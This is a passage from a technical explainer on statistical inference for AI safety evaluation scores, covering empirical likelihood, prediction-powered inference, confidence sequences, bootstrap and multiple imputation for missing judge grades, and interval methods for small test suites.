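Simulations offer some evidence that the asymmetry helps. Wang, Wen and Zou (2025), in *Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference*, compared 90% intervals for an average using 100 labelled values and up to 3,000 unlabelled ones. Every method's intervals missed the true average about 10% of the time, even with heavily skewed data. But intervals from refined versions of prediction-powered inference missed noticeably more often on one side than on the other, while the empirical-likelihood intervals' misses were more evenly balanced.

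### Joint regions for two metrics

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything, so evaluators often report the over-refusal rate as well. Suppose they also send the model 200 harmless requests and it refuses 12, an over-refusal rate of 6.0%. The 95% interval for this rate alone runs from 3.3% to 9.9%.

The two metrics use different prompts, so evaluators can reweight each set separately and add the two values of −2 log R. The sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a 95% cutoff of 5.99. The joint region contains every pair of rates for which this sum is 5.99 or less.

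| Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Sum of −2 log R | In the 95% region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 9.0% | 2.9 + 2.5 = 5.4 | Yes |
| 20.4% | 9.8% | 3.6 + 3.7 = 7.4 | No |
| 21.0% | 6.0% | 4.9 + 0.0 = 4.9 | Yes |

The region excludes an attack success rate of 20.4% paired with an over-refusal rate of 9.8%, although each rate is inside its own interval, because both estimates would have to be far from the true rates at once. An attack success rate of 21.0% is outside its own interval, but the region includes it if the over-refusal rate is close to 6%.

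When two metrics come from the same outputs, a single set of weights has to reproduce both averages. For example, a judge might grade each output for harmfulness and for how specific its instructions are. If harmful outputs also tend to be specific, the region tilts, because reweighting that raises one average tends to raise the other. Evaluators don't have to choose an ellipse or any other shape in advance. Salloum (2018), in *Empirical likelihood confidence regions for the parameters of a two phases nonlinear model*, prefers empirical likelihood to the bootstrap (which resamples the data) because a bootstrap region requires a choice of shape and orientation.

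Sometimes evaluators know which of two rates is higher. They might test each prompt with and without a jailbreak, and assume that the jailbreak never lowers the average success rate. *Empirical likelihood confidence regions for ordered bivariate means* (2026) builds this order into the likelihood ratio by comparing each proposed pair of rates with the best-fitting pair that respects the order. The resulting region differs from the ordinary region with the forbidden part cut off when the observed rates come out in the wrong order.

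### Adding the missing grades

An interval from 13.5% to 20.5% still describes only the 440 graded attempts. To cover all 500, evaluators can give every planned attempt a weight and require the weights to satisfy two kinds of equation. The grade equation applies inverse-probability weighting:

Σᵢ wᵢ × (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − μ) = 0

The balance equations use recorded features h(X), which the evaluator has for every attempt:

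Σᵢ wᵢ × (Rᵢ/πᵢ − 1) × h(Xᵢ) = 0

As before, Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i has a grade, and πᵢ is its chance of having one. The balance equations require the scaled-up graded attempts to match all the planned attempts on each feature. For example, if h marks severe attempts, the share of severe attempts must be the same in both. An ungraded attempt adds nothing to the grade equation, but it affects the score through the balance equations.

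There are now more equations than unknowns. Qin and Lawless showed in 1994 how empirical likelihood handles this. Evaluators find the score μ̂ that needs the least reweighting, then compare every other score with it by calculating −2 log(R(μ)/R(μ̂)). Gao and colleagues use this approach in AAELI, their method for combining human audits with language model verdicts. They prove that the statistic follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when evaluators themselves set the probability of obtaining each human grade.

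In the 500-attempt example, let h consist of one indicator for standard attempts and one for severe attempts. If π is set to the graded share of each type (96.7% and 75%, respectively), equal weights satisfy both balance equations. The grade equation then gives 90 successes out of 500, or 18.0%, which matches the estimate from weighting.

The balance equations also protect against bad values of π. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives every attempt an 88% chance of being graded. The grade equation alone then returns the complete-case estimate of 16.8%, because at equal weights the 150 graded severe attempts represent only about 170 attempts instead of 200. The balance equation for severe attempts raises their weights to make up the difference, and the estimate returns to 18.0%. In this respect, the balance equations serve the same purpose as the predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

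The resulting 95% interval is 14.5% to 21.9%, compared with 14.3% to 21.7% from the normal approximation. The evaluators estimated π from the data, which can make the chi-squared cutoff inaccurate, but with an indicator for every group the values of π cancel out of the ratio. If π comes from a logistic regression on many features, it generally doesn't cancel, and the cutoff needs checking.

Gao and colleagues show how the choice of h affects precision. The variance is the efficient variance from the previous section plus a penalty,

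E[ ((1 − π(X))/π(X)) × (m(X) − μ − b·h(X))² ]

where b takes the value that makes the penalty smallest. The penalty measures how much of the variation in the average grade m(X) the features leave unexplained. Group indicators leave none, so the standard error is again 1.88 percentage points. Omitting the balance equations would raise it only to 1.89 points if the chances of a grade were known, because severity explains little of the variation between attempts. A judge's verdict on every output would usually explain far more. It doesn't matter if that judge is consistently harsh or lenient, because b rescales its scores automatically.

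The equations extend to several metrics. If an output has a harmfulness grade but no specificity grade, it contributes to the grade equation for harmfulness and to the balance equations for both metrics. An analyst therefore doesn't have to discard every output that lacks one of its grades. This still assumes that grades are missing at random given the recorded features.

### Why imputation breaks the cutoff

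Filling in the 60 missing grades and then applying ordinary empirical likelihood to all 500 numbers gives an interval that is too narrow. Suppose an evaluator gives each ungraded standard attempt the value 0.10 and each ungraded severe attempt 0.30. The average is 18.0%, as it should be, but the cutoff of 3.84 gives an interval from 15.1% to 21.3%.

The reason is clearest from an approximation that holds for large samples:

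−2 log R(μ) ≈ n(μ̂ − μ)² / S²

S² is the average squared deviation of the n numbers from their mean. The chi-squared cutoff works only if S²/n is the variance of μ̂, as it is for 500 real, independent grades. But the filled-in values are close to the overall average, so they make S² smaller, while the true variance of μ̂ is larger than it would be with all 500 grades.

Wang and Chen (2009), in *Empirical Likelihood for Estimating Equations with Missing Values*, give the size of the mismatch. For an average, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution multiplied by V₁/V₂, where

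V₁ = E[ s²(X)/π(X) ] + Var{m(X)}

V₂ = E[ s²(X) × π(X) ] + Var{m(X)}

In the example, V₁ is 0.1775 and V₂ is 0.1248, so their ratio is 1.42. An evaluator who used a cutoff of 3.84 would get intervals with about 90% coverage instead of 95%. The right cutoff is 3.84 × 1.42 = 5.46, which gives an interval from 14.5% to 21.9%, the same as the interval from the balance equations to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

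Wang and Chen replace each missing value with several random draws from the observed values of similar cases, rather than with an average. Random draws also work for targets such as correlations and medians. They found 20 draws sufficient in most situations. In the 500-attempt example, a single draw per missing grade would raise the standard error from 1.88 to 2.00 points, while 20 draws would raise it only to 1.89.

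For targets more complicated than an average, the limiting distribution is a mixture of several chi-squared variables with unknown multipliers. Wang and Chen therefore estimate the cutoff with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from all the attempts, including those with imputed grades.
2. Discard the imputed grades in the new sample and impute them again, using only its observed grades.
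3. Calculate the empirical-likelihood statistic for the new sample at the original estimate.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the statistics as the cutoff.

The second step is essential. If evaluators kept the old imputed grades, the bootstrap would treat them as real data and miss the uncertainty that imputation adds.

Wang and Chen tested the procedure on the correlation between two measurements, one of which was sometimes missing. The table shows the coverage of the 95% intervals over 1,000 simulated data sets of 200 cases each.

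| When the second measurement was missing | Complete cases only | Inverse-probability weighting | Imputation with bootstrap cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often when the first was near zero | 82.4% | 79.9% | 95.5% |
| Completely at random (35% of cases) | 93.7% | 83.2% | 94.2% |
| Half the time when the first was positive, otherwise never | 78.8% | 82.0% | 93.6% |

The results support the bootstrap cutoff, but they are weaker evidence against weighting than they appear. Wang and Chen attribute the weighted intervals' poor coverage to the normal approximation. But the weighted estimates in the first row had a standard deviation of 0.073, so the intervals should have been about 0.29 wide, and they averaged only 0.21. Much of the poor coverage must therefore have come from a standard error that was too small. A better standard error might have corrected most of it without empirical likelihood.

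The ordinary chi-squared cutoff can still be valid after imputation. Salloum proves this for a regression with outcomes missing at random (MAR), and shows that the cutoff is also valid for complete cases and weighted cases. The regression estimates the relationship between the outcome and the recorded features. Under MAR, that relationship is the same in cases with and without an observed outcome, so complete cases give an unbiased estimate of it, but not of an overall score.

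The problem can also arise without imputation. In *Extending the Scope of Empirical Likelihood*, Hjort, McKeague and Van Keilegom (2009) study equations that contain any quantity estimated in a separate step, and warn that the right cutoff is sometimes intractable. An evaluator with only a few groups can avoid the problem by using the balance equations with an indicator for each group.

### Judge verdicts as a constraint

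Wang and colleagues connect empirical likelihood with prediction-powered inference. Their method, EPI, weights only the human-graded outputs. It requires the weighted average of the judge's verdicts on these outputs to equal the unweighted average of its verdicts on all outputs.

In the earlier example of human grading, a language-model judge flagged 120 of 500 outputs (24%), but 25 of the 100 that people graded. EPI therefore reduces the total weight of the flagged outputs from 25% to 24%. Fifteen of the 25 flagged outputs and three of the 75 others were successes, so the estimate is

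0.24 × 15/25 + 0.76 × 3/75 = 17.4%

PPI++ gave the same estimate but needed a separate step to choose how much the judge's verdicts count. EPI makes that adjustment through its weights.

The cutoff needs another correction here, because the average prediction is itself an estimate from the 500 outputs. In their Theorem 2, Wang and colleagues show that the statistic follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. For an average there is only one term. If γ is the share of outputs with a human grade and R² is the squared correlation between predictions and grades, its weight works out to

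1 + γR² / (1 − R²)

With γ = 0.2 and R² of about 0.40, the cutoff is 4.35 and the 95% interval is 11.6% to 24.0%. PPI++ with a normal approximation gave 11.2% to 23.7%.

The predictions reduce the variance by a fraction (1 − γ)R², so the gain is proportional to the share of outputs without a grade. This makes EPI much less useful for filling occasional gaps than for stretching a small human sample:

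| | 100 of 500 graded | 440 of 500 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Share without a grade | 80% | 12% |
| Reduction in variance (R² = 0.40) | 32% | 4.8% |
| Correct 95% cutoff | 4.35 | 6.10 |
| Coverage if the evaluator uses 3.84 | 93% | 88% |

With 440 grades, using the predictions would reduce the standard error by only about 2.4%, and failing to correct the cutoff would harm the interval far more than the predictions would improve it.

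EPI also assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample. The 440 graded attempts aren't one, since 34% of them are severe, compared with 40% of all 500 attempts. Using severity as the constraint would restore the 40% share and give 18.0%, but the theorem that supplies the cutoff doesn't cover this use.

Poor predictions can't make EPI less precise than human grades alone, at least in large samples and with one equation per unknown. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on 1,500 labelled and 6,000 unlabelled cases, using each method to test a slightly wrong value of the coefficients. A higher percentage means the method correctly rejected that value more often.

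| Method | Best predictions | Worst predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | 20% | 20% |
| Original PPI | 47% | 16% |
| EPI with polynomial features | 58% | 57% |

With the worst predictions, PPI did worse than ignoring the predictions. EPI barely changed, but partly because its constraints also included powers and products of the recorded features, which contained the true relationship in this simulation. The features of a prompt are unlikely to predict harmful outputs so well.

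### Intervals that allow evaluators to stop at any time

Every interval so far assumes that evaluators decide in advance how many grades to collect and calculate the interval once. In practice, they may check results as they come in and stop when the interval looks narrow enough or the score looks acceptable. Each check is another opportunity to get a misleading interval by chance, so a 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage.

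Gao and colleagues solve this by betting against each proposed score. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against a score of 25% before each grade arrives. If 25% is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Evaluators can therefore reject a score once the gambler betting against it has $20. The scores not yet rejected after each grade form an interval, and these intervals make up a confidence sequence. With at least 95% probability, all of them contain the true score, so evaluators can stop at any point, even if they change their stopping rule after looking at the data.

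A bet of size λ multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Yᵢ − μ) at each grade, and the same factor appears in empirical likelihood's −2 log R. The best fixed bet would have turned $1 into 1/R(μ) dollars. Over the 440 graded attempts, that is about $5,200 against μ = 25% but only about $4.27 against μ = 20%. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so AAELI spreads the money over a range of bets.

Allowing evaluators to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. In simulations with 10,000 outputs and human grades for about 20% of them, the final interval in AAELI's confidence sequence was 0.054 wide on average. An interval from the same design, calculated only once at the end, was 0.034 wide.

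AAELI also chooses which outputs people grade. It starts by sampling outputs at random at a constant rate. It then uses the grades collected so far to identify the outputs whose human verdicts are hardest to predict, and audits those more often. The choice never depends on the unseen grade, so each output's probability of being audited is known exactly.

Gao and colleagues tested AAELI on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the human preference, which was about 62% of the time over 10,000 comparisons. To reach an interval 0.10 wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average, roughly 21% fewer than the 1,100 or so needed by RASI, the best of the other methods. For an interval 0.07 wide, AAELI needed about 1,970 labels, and no other method reached that width within the labeling budget. On two collections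 of news articles and headlines, the reductions at a width of 0.10 were 15% and 17%.

Empirical likelihood itself accounts for little of this saving. When Gao and colleagues replaced the learned audit rule with uniform sampling in the simulations, the number of labels needed for an interval 0.06 wide rose by about 12%. They also compared AAELI with an ordinary doubly robust score, using identical labels and the same set of possible bets. The two performed similarly when the predictions were well calibrated, although AAELI still needed fewer labels for the narrowest intervals. AAELI had a clearer advantage when the predictions were systematically distorted, because its equations correct for the distortion.

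Coverage stayed above 95% even when the simulated judges were biased, made highly correlated errors or all failed on the same 8% of outputs. This is because the guarantee depends on the random choice of outputs to audit and not on the quality of the judges. But it requires a human grade for every output that AAELI selects. If graders skip some, the probability that an output gets graded is no longer known and the guarantee fails. The method also assumes that human grades are correct and that the mix of outputs doesn't change during the evaluation. For the 60 missing grades in the 500-attempt example, AAELI would be most useful for planning a re-grading audit, where evaluators control which attempts people grade.

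## Intervals from resampling and multiple imputation

The intervals so far have each needed a variance formula or a chi-squared cutoff that someone derived for that kind of score. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced a general alternative, the bootstrap, which replaces the derivation with computation. Evaluators draw many new data sets from their own log, recalculate the score on each, and see how much it varies. For the weighted score in the 500-attempt example, the steps are:

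1. Draw 500 attempts at random, with replacement, from the 500 in the log. Each keeps its severity and either its grade or its missing flag. Some attempts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Work out the graded share of standard and severe attempts in the new sample, and from these the new weights.
3. Calculate the weighted success rate.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

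The numbers of severe attempts, missing grades and successes all vary between resamples, as they would if the evaluators repeated the whole evaluation. The resampled scores have a standard deviation of about 1.88 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 14.4% to 21.8%, compared with 14.3% to 21.7% from the normal approximation.

Evaluators should re-estimate the weights in every resample. Keeping the original weights of 1.034 and 1.333 would give a standard error of 1.95 points, which is slightly too large because re-estimated weights compensate for chance variation in how many severe attempts have grades. Evaluators should also re-estimate anything else that comes from the log, such as a regression that predicts the chance of a grade.

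The bootstrap can't give a useful interval for a group with almost no grades. For example, the judge graded only one of the 20 attempts on one chemical. About 37% of the resamples will leave out that attempt and have no success rate for the group. In the rest, the group's rate will always equal that one grade, either 0% or 100%. Merging the group with the other severe attempts before resampling avoids both problems.

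### Correcting the percentiles for skew

Percentile intervals can be inaccurate when a score has a skewed distribution. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resampled scores but reads the limits off at different percentiles. As Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, explains, the adjustment depends on two numbers. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled scores that fall below the original score, converted to a standard normal value (a share of 50% gives zero). The acceleration a comes from the jackknife, which recalculates the score with each attempt left out in turn. If dᵢ is the average of these leave-one-out scores minus the score without attempt i, then

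a = Σ dᵢ³ / ( 6 × (Σ dᵢ²)^1.5 )

The lower limit is at the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The upper limit uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, these are the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In the 500-attempt example, both numbers are about 0.013. The limits move to roughly the 3.0th and 97.9th percentiles, and the interval becomes 14.5% to 21.9%, the same as the empirical likelihood interval.

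The correction is larger for the earlier example of 100 harm scores, most of them zero. The percentile interval for the average is 0.04 to 0.57, and the BCa interval is 0.06 to about 0.7. But the acceleration here depends almost entirely on the two outputs that scored 10. A job-search company that tested bootstrap methods for language-model evaluations in 2026 warns that the corrections are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most. In its simulations, BCa made no measurable difference to intervals for plain accuracy.

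### Filling in the missing grades once

An evaluator might fill in the 60 missing grades so that ordinary software can handle the table. Filling in the 16 successes expected under MAR gives the right score, 18.0%, but a standard error of 1.72 points instead of the correct 1.88. The resulting "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 93% of the time. Bootstrapping the completed table understates the uncertainty in the same way.

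Filling in the grades at random makes the problem worse. Suppose the evaluator gives each missing standard attempt a 10% chance of being a success and each missing severe attempt a 30% chance. The score then also depends on the luck of these draws, which adds a variance of

(10 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.21) / 500² = 0.000046

and raises the true standard error to 2.00 points. The software would still report about 1.72, and coverage would fall to about 91%.

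According to Indeed, the original code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark for language models, fills in a random answer when it can't find one in the model's response. In Indeed's tests, 31% of Llama 3 8B Instruct's step-by-step responses to 717 biology questions were in the wrong format. If a random answer had a one in ten chance of being right, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across random seeds. Indeed instead marked these responses wrong, which seems better here because in most of them the model replied that it was ready for a question it had already received.

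The error grows with the share of missing data. Robbins, Burgette and Bauhoff (2023), in *Resampling Methods with Imputed Data*, simulated surveys in which about a third of the yes-or-no answers were missing. They imputed the missing answers five times and drew 250 bootstrap samples. The 95% intervals contained the true average 77.6% of the time when they reused the same imputed answers in every sample, and 94.9% of the time when they imputed the answers afresh in each sample.

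### Repeating the imputation in every resample

In *Missing Data, Imputation, and the Bootstrap* (1994), Efron found that the simplest form of bootstrap interval gave convenient and accurate answers with missing data. Shao and Sitter (1996) developed his suggestion for surveys. Their procedure, which Lahiri describes in *On the Impact of Bootstrap in Survey Sampling and Small-Area Estimation* (2003), imputes each resample afresh from that resample's own observed values. Wang and Chen do the same to calibrate their empirical-likelihood cutoff.

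In the 500-attempt example, the success rate among graded severe attempts might be 27% in one resample and 34% in another. The evaluator would fill in each resample's missing severe grades using that resample's rate, so the variation in scores across resamples includes uncertainty about the rate. This gives the correct standard error, which is 1.88 points with expected values and 2.00 points with single random draws.

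Lahiri describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues used a variant of Shao and Sitter's bootstrap on a survey of 47,105 American public-school teachers. For one question about teachers' other duties, 24% of the answers were imputed. Allowing for the imputation increased the standard errors for every answer category, by a factor of up to 2.1. The imputation method may have contributed to the increase, since it could copy one teacher's answer into several consecutive gaps.

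Random fills add much more noise to the jackknife than to an ordinary bootstrap. Leaving out one attempt in 500 barely changes the score, so the jackknife multiplies the small differences between its scores by a large factor. This also multiplies the noise from random fills. Robbins and colleagues show that with G groups left out in turn and m fills averaged each time, the noise adds (G − 1)/m times the variance of a single fill. For an ordinary bootstrap, it adds only 1/m times that variance. With 500 attempts and one fill, the jackknife standard error in the example would be about 15 points. The same noise would ruin the BCa acceleration, so evaluators should use weights or expected values for that step.

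Imputing expected values also has the advantage of giving the same answer every time when the score is an average. *Standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation* (2021) recommends this approach for clinical trials, but requires analysts to refit the imputation model, impute again and repeat the analysis on every resample.

Some published error bars are calculated without refitting the model that predicts missing ratings. *Marformer* (2026) presents a model that predicts missing ratings from people and language models. One of its data sets has 225 conversations, each rated by at most 3 of 24 human judges, so at least seven-eighths of the possible human ratings are missing. The paper's error bands come from resampling conversations with the fitted model held fixed, so they omit the uncertainty from training the model on one particular set of ratings.

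### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation accounts for the missing grades without resampling the whole log. Van Buuren's *Historic overview* traces the method to 1977 and a US Census Bureau survey with missing incomes. The bureau filled each gap with an income from a similar respondent. Fritz Scheuren pointed out that nobody could then calculate the variance properly, and asked Rubin for a solution. Rubin proposed making several completed versions of the data, and set out the full method in a 1987 book.

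For the 500-attempt example, the evaluator repeats the following steps M times:

1. Draw a plausible success rate for standard attempts and another for severe attempts, given the grades available. For severe attempts, with 45 successes and 105 failures, the draws centre on 30% with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.
2. Fill in each missing grade at random, using the rate drawn for its type.
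3. Calculate the success rate in the completed table, and its variance by the usual formula.

The final score is the average of the M success rates. To find its variance, let W be the average of the M variances from step 3, and let B be the variance of the M success rates around their own average. Rubin's rule is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the variance the score would have if every grade were real, here 0.18 × 0.82 / 500 = 0.000295. B measures the evaluator's uncertainty about the missing grades. Filling in individual grades at random contributes 0.000046 and uncertainty about the success rates contributes 0.000014, so B is 0.000060. As M grows, T approaches 0.000355, and its square root is the same 1.88 points as before.

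| Completed tables (M) | Standard error | Variation in the score if the evaluator imputed again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 points | 0.55 points |
| 5 | 1.92 points | 0.35 points |
| 20 | 1.89 points | 0.17 points |
| 100 | 1.89 points | 0.08 points |
| No limit | 1.88 points | 0 |

Five completed tables are enough for a reasonable standard error, but two evaluators with the same log could easily report scores half a point apart. Adding tables takes almost no extra computation when the fills are simple random draws. When M is small, the interval should use a t distribution with (M − 1) × (T / ((1 + 1/M)B))² degrees of freedom instead of the normal. For M = 5, this only raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.98.

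Step 1 is easy to overlook. An evaluator who skipped it and filled in missing grades using success rates of exactly 30% for severe attempts and 10% for standard ones would get a standard error of 1.85 points, close to 1.88. But if the judge had graded only 50 of the 200 severe attempts, still with a 30% success rate, the correct standard error would be 2.83 points and skipping step 1 would give 2.06, because with so few grades most of the uncertainty is about the success rate.

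Evaluators who ask a language model to guess the missing grades can underestimate the variance. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of filling in survey answers and uses Rubin's rules to combine the results. Only one of the methods, a conventional statistical one, draws the parameters of its imputation model, so the others, including the language models, can give a variance that is too small. Asking a language model for the same grade 20 times shows how much its guesses vary, but not how far its typical guess may be from the correct grade.

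The evaluator can also draw plausible rates without choosing a distribution for them, by using the approximate Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin and Schenker published in 1986. The evaluator would draw 150 grades with replacement from the 150 graded severe attempts, then draw the 50 missing grades from that new set, and do the same for standard attempts. Repeating both draws for each completed table lets the success rate vary by about the right amount, although Lahiri notes that small samples need adjustments.

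### When multiple imputation and the bootstrap disagree

The two methods agree in the example because the variance of the weighted estimate also divides into W, from ordinary variation between attempts, and B, from the missing grades. The square root of B is 0.77 points, the standard error found earlier for the fixed set of 500 outputs. An evaluator who wants the fixed-set interval can therefore leave out W.

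This division fails if the imputation uses information or assumptions that the analysis doesn't. Suppose the 200 severe attempts were 100 on model A and 100 on model B, all 50 missing grades were for model A, and the observed success rate was 30% for both models. The evaluator assumes the models share one true rate, fills the gaps using all 150 grades, then reports a score for model A alone. If the assumption is correct, the true standard error of that score is 4.6 points. Rubin's rule gives 5.9 because it calculates W as if the analysis had used only model A's 100 attempts, although the imputation made the score more precise by using model B's grades. Repeating the imputation in every bootstrap sample gives the right answer because it measures how much the reported score varies.

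Statisticians call the imputation and analysis congenial when both are consistent with a single model. Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, tested what happens when the two are uncongenial or contain the same error. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals with 10 imputations and, for methods that use the bootstrap, 200 bootstrap samples.

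| Situation | Rubin's rule | Impute, then bootstrap | Bootstrap, then impute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation and analysis match | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Analysis of men only, imputation from both sexes | 98.2% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Treated patients' missing results imputed partly from the control group | 99.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Both models wrongly assume equal variance in men and women | 91.3% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

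The order of bootstrapping and imputation matters. Bootstrapping each completed data set only replaces the formula for W, so it doesn't fix the fault in Rubin's rule. In the third row, the intervals were 63% wider than necessary. The last row is more worrying because Rubin's rule gave intervals that were too narrow.

The better order needs 2,000 imputations in this case, instead of 10. Using a single random fill per bootstrap sample would cut the number to 200, but in the same tests the percentile intervals then covered the true value 98% to 99% of the time, because they included the noise of the individual fills. Von Hippel and Bartlett impute each bootstrap sample twice, use the difference between the two results to estimate this noise, and subtract it. Their method takes 400 imputations, and in Bartlett and Hughes's tests it gave coverage of 94% to 95%. Using fewer imputations matters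 if each one requires training a model or paying for calls to one.

An analyst who has only the completed data sets can't bootstrap the original log. Murray's review *Multiple Imputation* (2018) describes a cautious alternative by Xie and Meng, which adds the two standard errors before squaring:

T = (√W + √B)² + B/M

In the 500-attempt example, this would raise the standard error from 1.88 to 2.49 points and widen the interval to 13.1–22.9%. That is much wider than necessary when the evaluator can see that the imputation and analysis match. The review also finds that an imputation model more flexible than the analysis is generally safer than a less flexible one. An evaluator who plans to report results by tested model should therefore include the tested model in the imputation.

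### What to resample

The bootstrap imitates how the data were sampled, so evaluators should resample whatever they drew independently. If they ran each of 100 prompts five times, the 500 attempts aren't independent, because some prompts work much better than others. They should draw 100 prompts with replacement and keep all five attempts for each, including the flags for missing grades. A judge that refuses to grade a prompt's topic may leave all five grades missing, and resampling single attempts would break up that pattern.

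In a simulation, Indeed tested several schemes on a classifier with four possible answers and 70% accuracy. This table gives the results for 200 inputs with five runs each.

| Scheme | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs and keep all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Resample inputs, then resample runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Resample inputs, then pick one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
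| Take the most common answer to each input, then resample inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling the runs as well as the inputs largely counts the variation between runs twice. Picking one run from each input gives the uncertainty of a single-run score, but the reported score averages five runs. Taking the most common answer for each input measures how often most attempts succeed, rather than the average success rate. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, a majority of five attempts would succeed only 4.4% of the time.

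Treating the attempts as independent is the more common mistake. With k attempts per prompt, the correct standard error is √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) times the one that assumes independence, where ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same prompt. At a success rate of 18%, 500 attempts on 100 prompts have a standard error of 1.72 points if ρ is 0, but 2.98 points if ρ is 0.5. Indeed's simulation used a very low ρ of about 0.025. When Indeed compared two ways of prompting real models on MMLU-Pro, its estimates of ρ for the difference in correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.89.

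Prompts may also share a source, such as a template, a news article or an author. Evaluators should then resample the sources and keep every prompt and attempt that belongs to each. Lahiri describes the equivalent rule for surveys that sample in several stages, such as towns and then households: the analyst resamples only the first-stage units, and doesn't need to know how the later stages worked. With few sources, the ordinary bootstrap noticeably understates the variance. The understatement is by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of units resampled, which is trivial for 500 independent attempts but 20% for five sources. Shao and Sitter's procedure corrects this by drawing n − 1 units instead of n. Saigo, Shao and Sitter later proposed a version of the bootstrap for randomly imputed data with very few units in each group, in *A repeated half-sample bootstrap and balanced repeated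 replications for randomly imputed data* (2001).

If the evaluators decided in advance to run 300 standard and 200 severe attempts, they should resample each type separately. This keeps the mix fixed in every resample and lowers the standard error from 1.88 to 1.83 points.

None of these schemes suits a claim about the fixed set of 500 outputs, for which evaluators should use B alone.

### Missing grades that depend on the outcome

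Resampling measures sampling error but does not correct for data that are missing not at random. If all 50 ungraded severe attempts were successes, the resampled scores would still centre on 18.0% instead of about 25%, because every resample would come from the same log.

*Inference with imputed data* describes missing data as an identification problem, in which an analyst who makes no assumptions has to consider every logically possible distribution of the missing values. Standard multiple imputation assumes that grades are missing at random (MAR), so it fills in the missing grades at the rates seen in the observed ones. An evaluator can use a different rate, but can't estimate it from the log.

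A re-grading audit can supply a success rate for the attempts without grades. In the earlier example, graders checked 30 of these 60 attempts and found 15 successes. The evaluator can keep those 30 grades and impute the other 30 from them, at a rate centred on 50% instead of the 10% and 30% from the log. The score is then 20.8%. The within-imputation variance W is 0.000329 and the between-imputation variance B is 0.000060, so the standard error is 1.97 points. Both the score and the standard error match the two-phase estimate.

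## How the intervals compare on small suites, rare successes and repeated attempts

In the 500-attempt example, the methods give nearly the same interval. After evaluators weight the grades by severity, the normal approximation gives 14.3% to 21.7%, and empirical likelihood and the BCa bootstrap both give 14.5% to 21.9%. The methods differ much more when a suite is small, when successes are rare, or when the score combines several attempts at the same prompt.

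### Small suites

Bowyer and colleagues simulated suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 pass-or-fail questions, with 20,000 data sets at each size and true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have, even with 10,000 resamples per bootstrap interval. They were also wider than intervals from other methods with the same actual coverage.

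One of the better methods is the Wilson interval. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives the limits

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the success rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which all success rates are equally plausible. After s successes in n grades, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

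Suppose a judge grades 20 outputs and finds one success:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0% to 15.0% |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.3% to 20.2% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| Exact | 0.1% to 24.9% |

If the true rate were 20%, a suite of 20 would produce at most one success 6.9% of the time. That is too often to rule out 20%, but the normal and bootstrap intervals exclude it because they end at about 15%.

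In the simulation, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage at every size. The exact interval's coverage is never below the stated level but is usually above it, so the interval is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score.

The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also drew accuracies from other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as the normal interval's. The Wilson interval assumes no distribution of accuracies, so its good result is more persuasive.

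The same failures occur with real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%. Others had zero width because a model had answered every question right or every question wrong. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the context. With 440 grades and a rate of 16.8%, the Wilson interval is 13.6% to 20.6%, about 0.3 percentage points higher than the normal one at each end.

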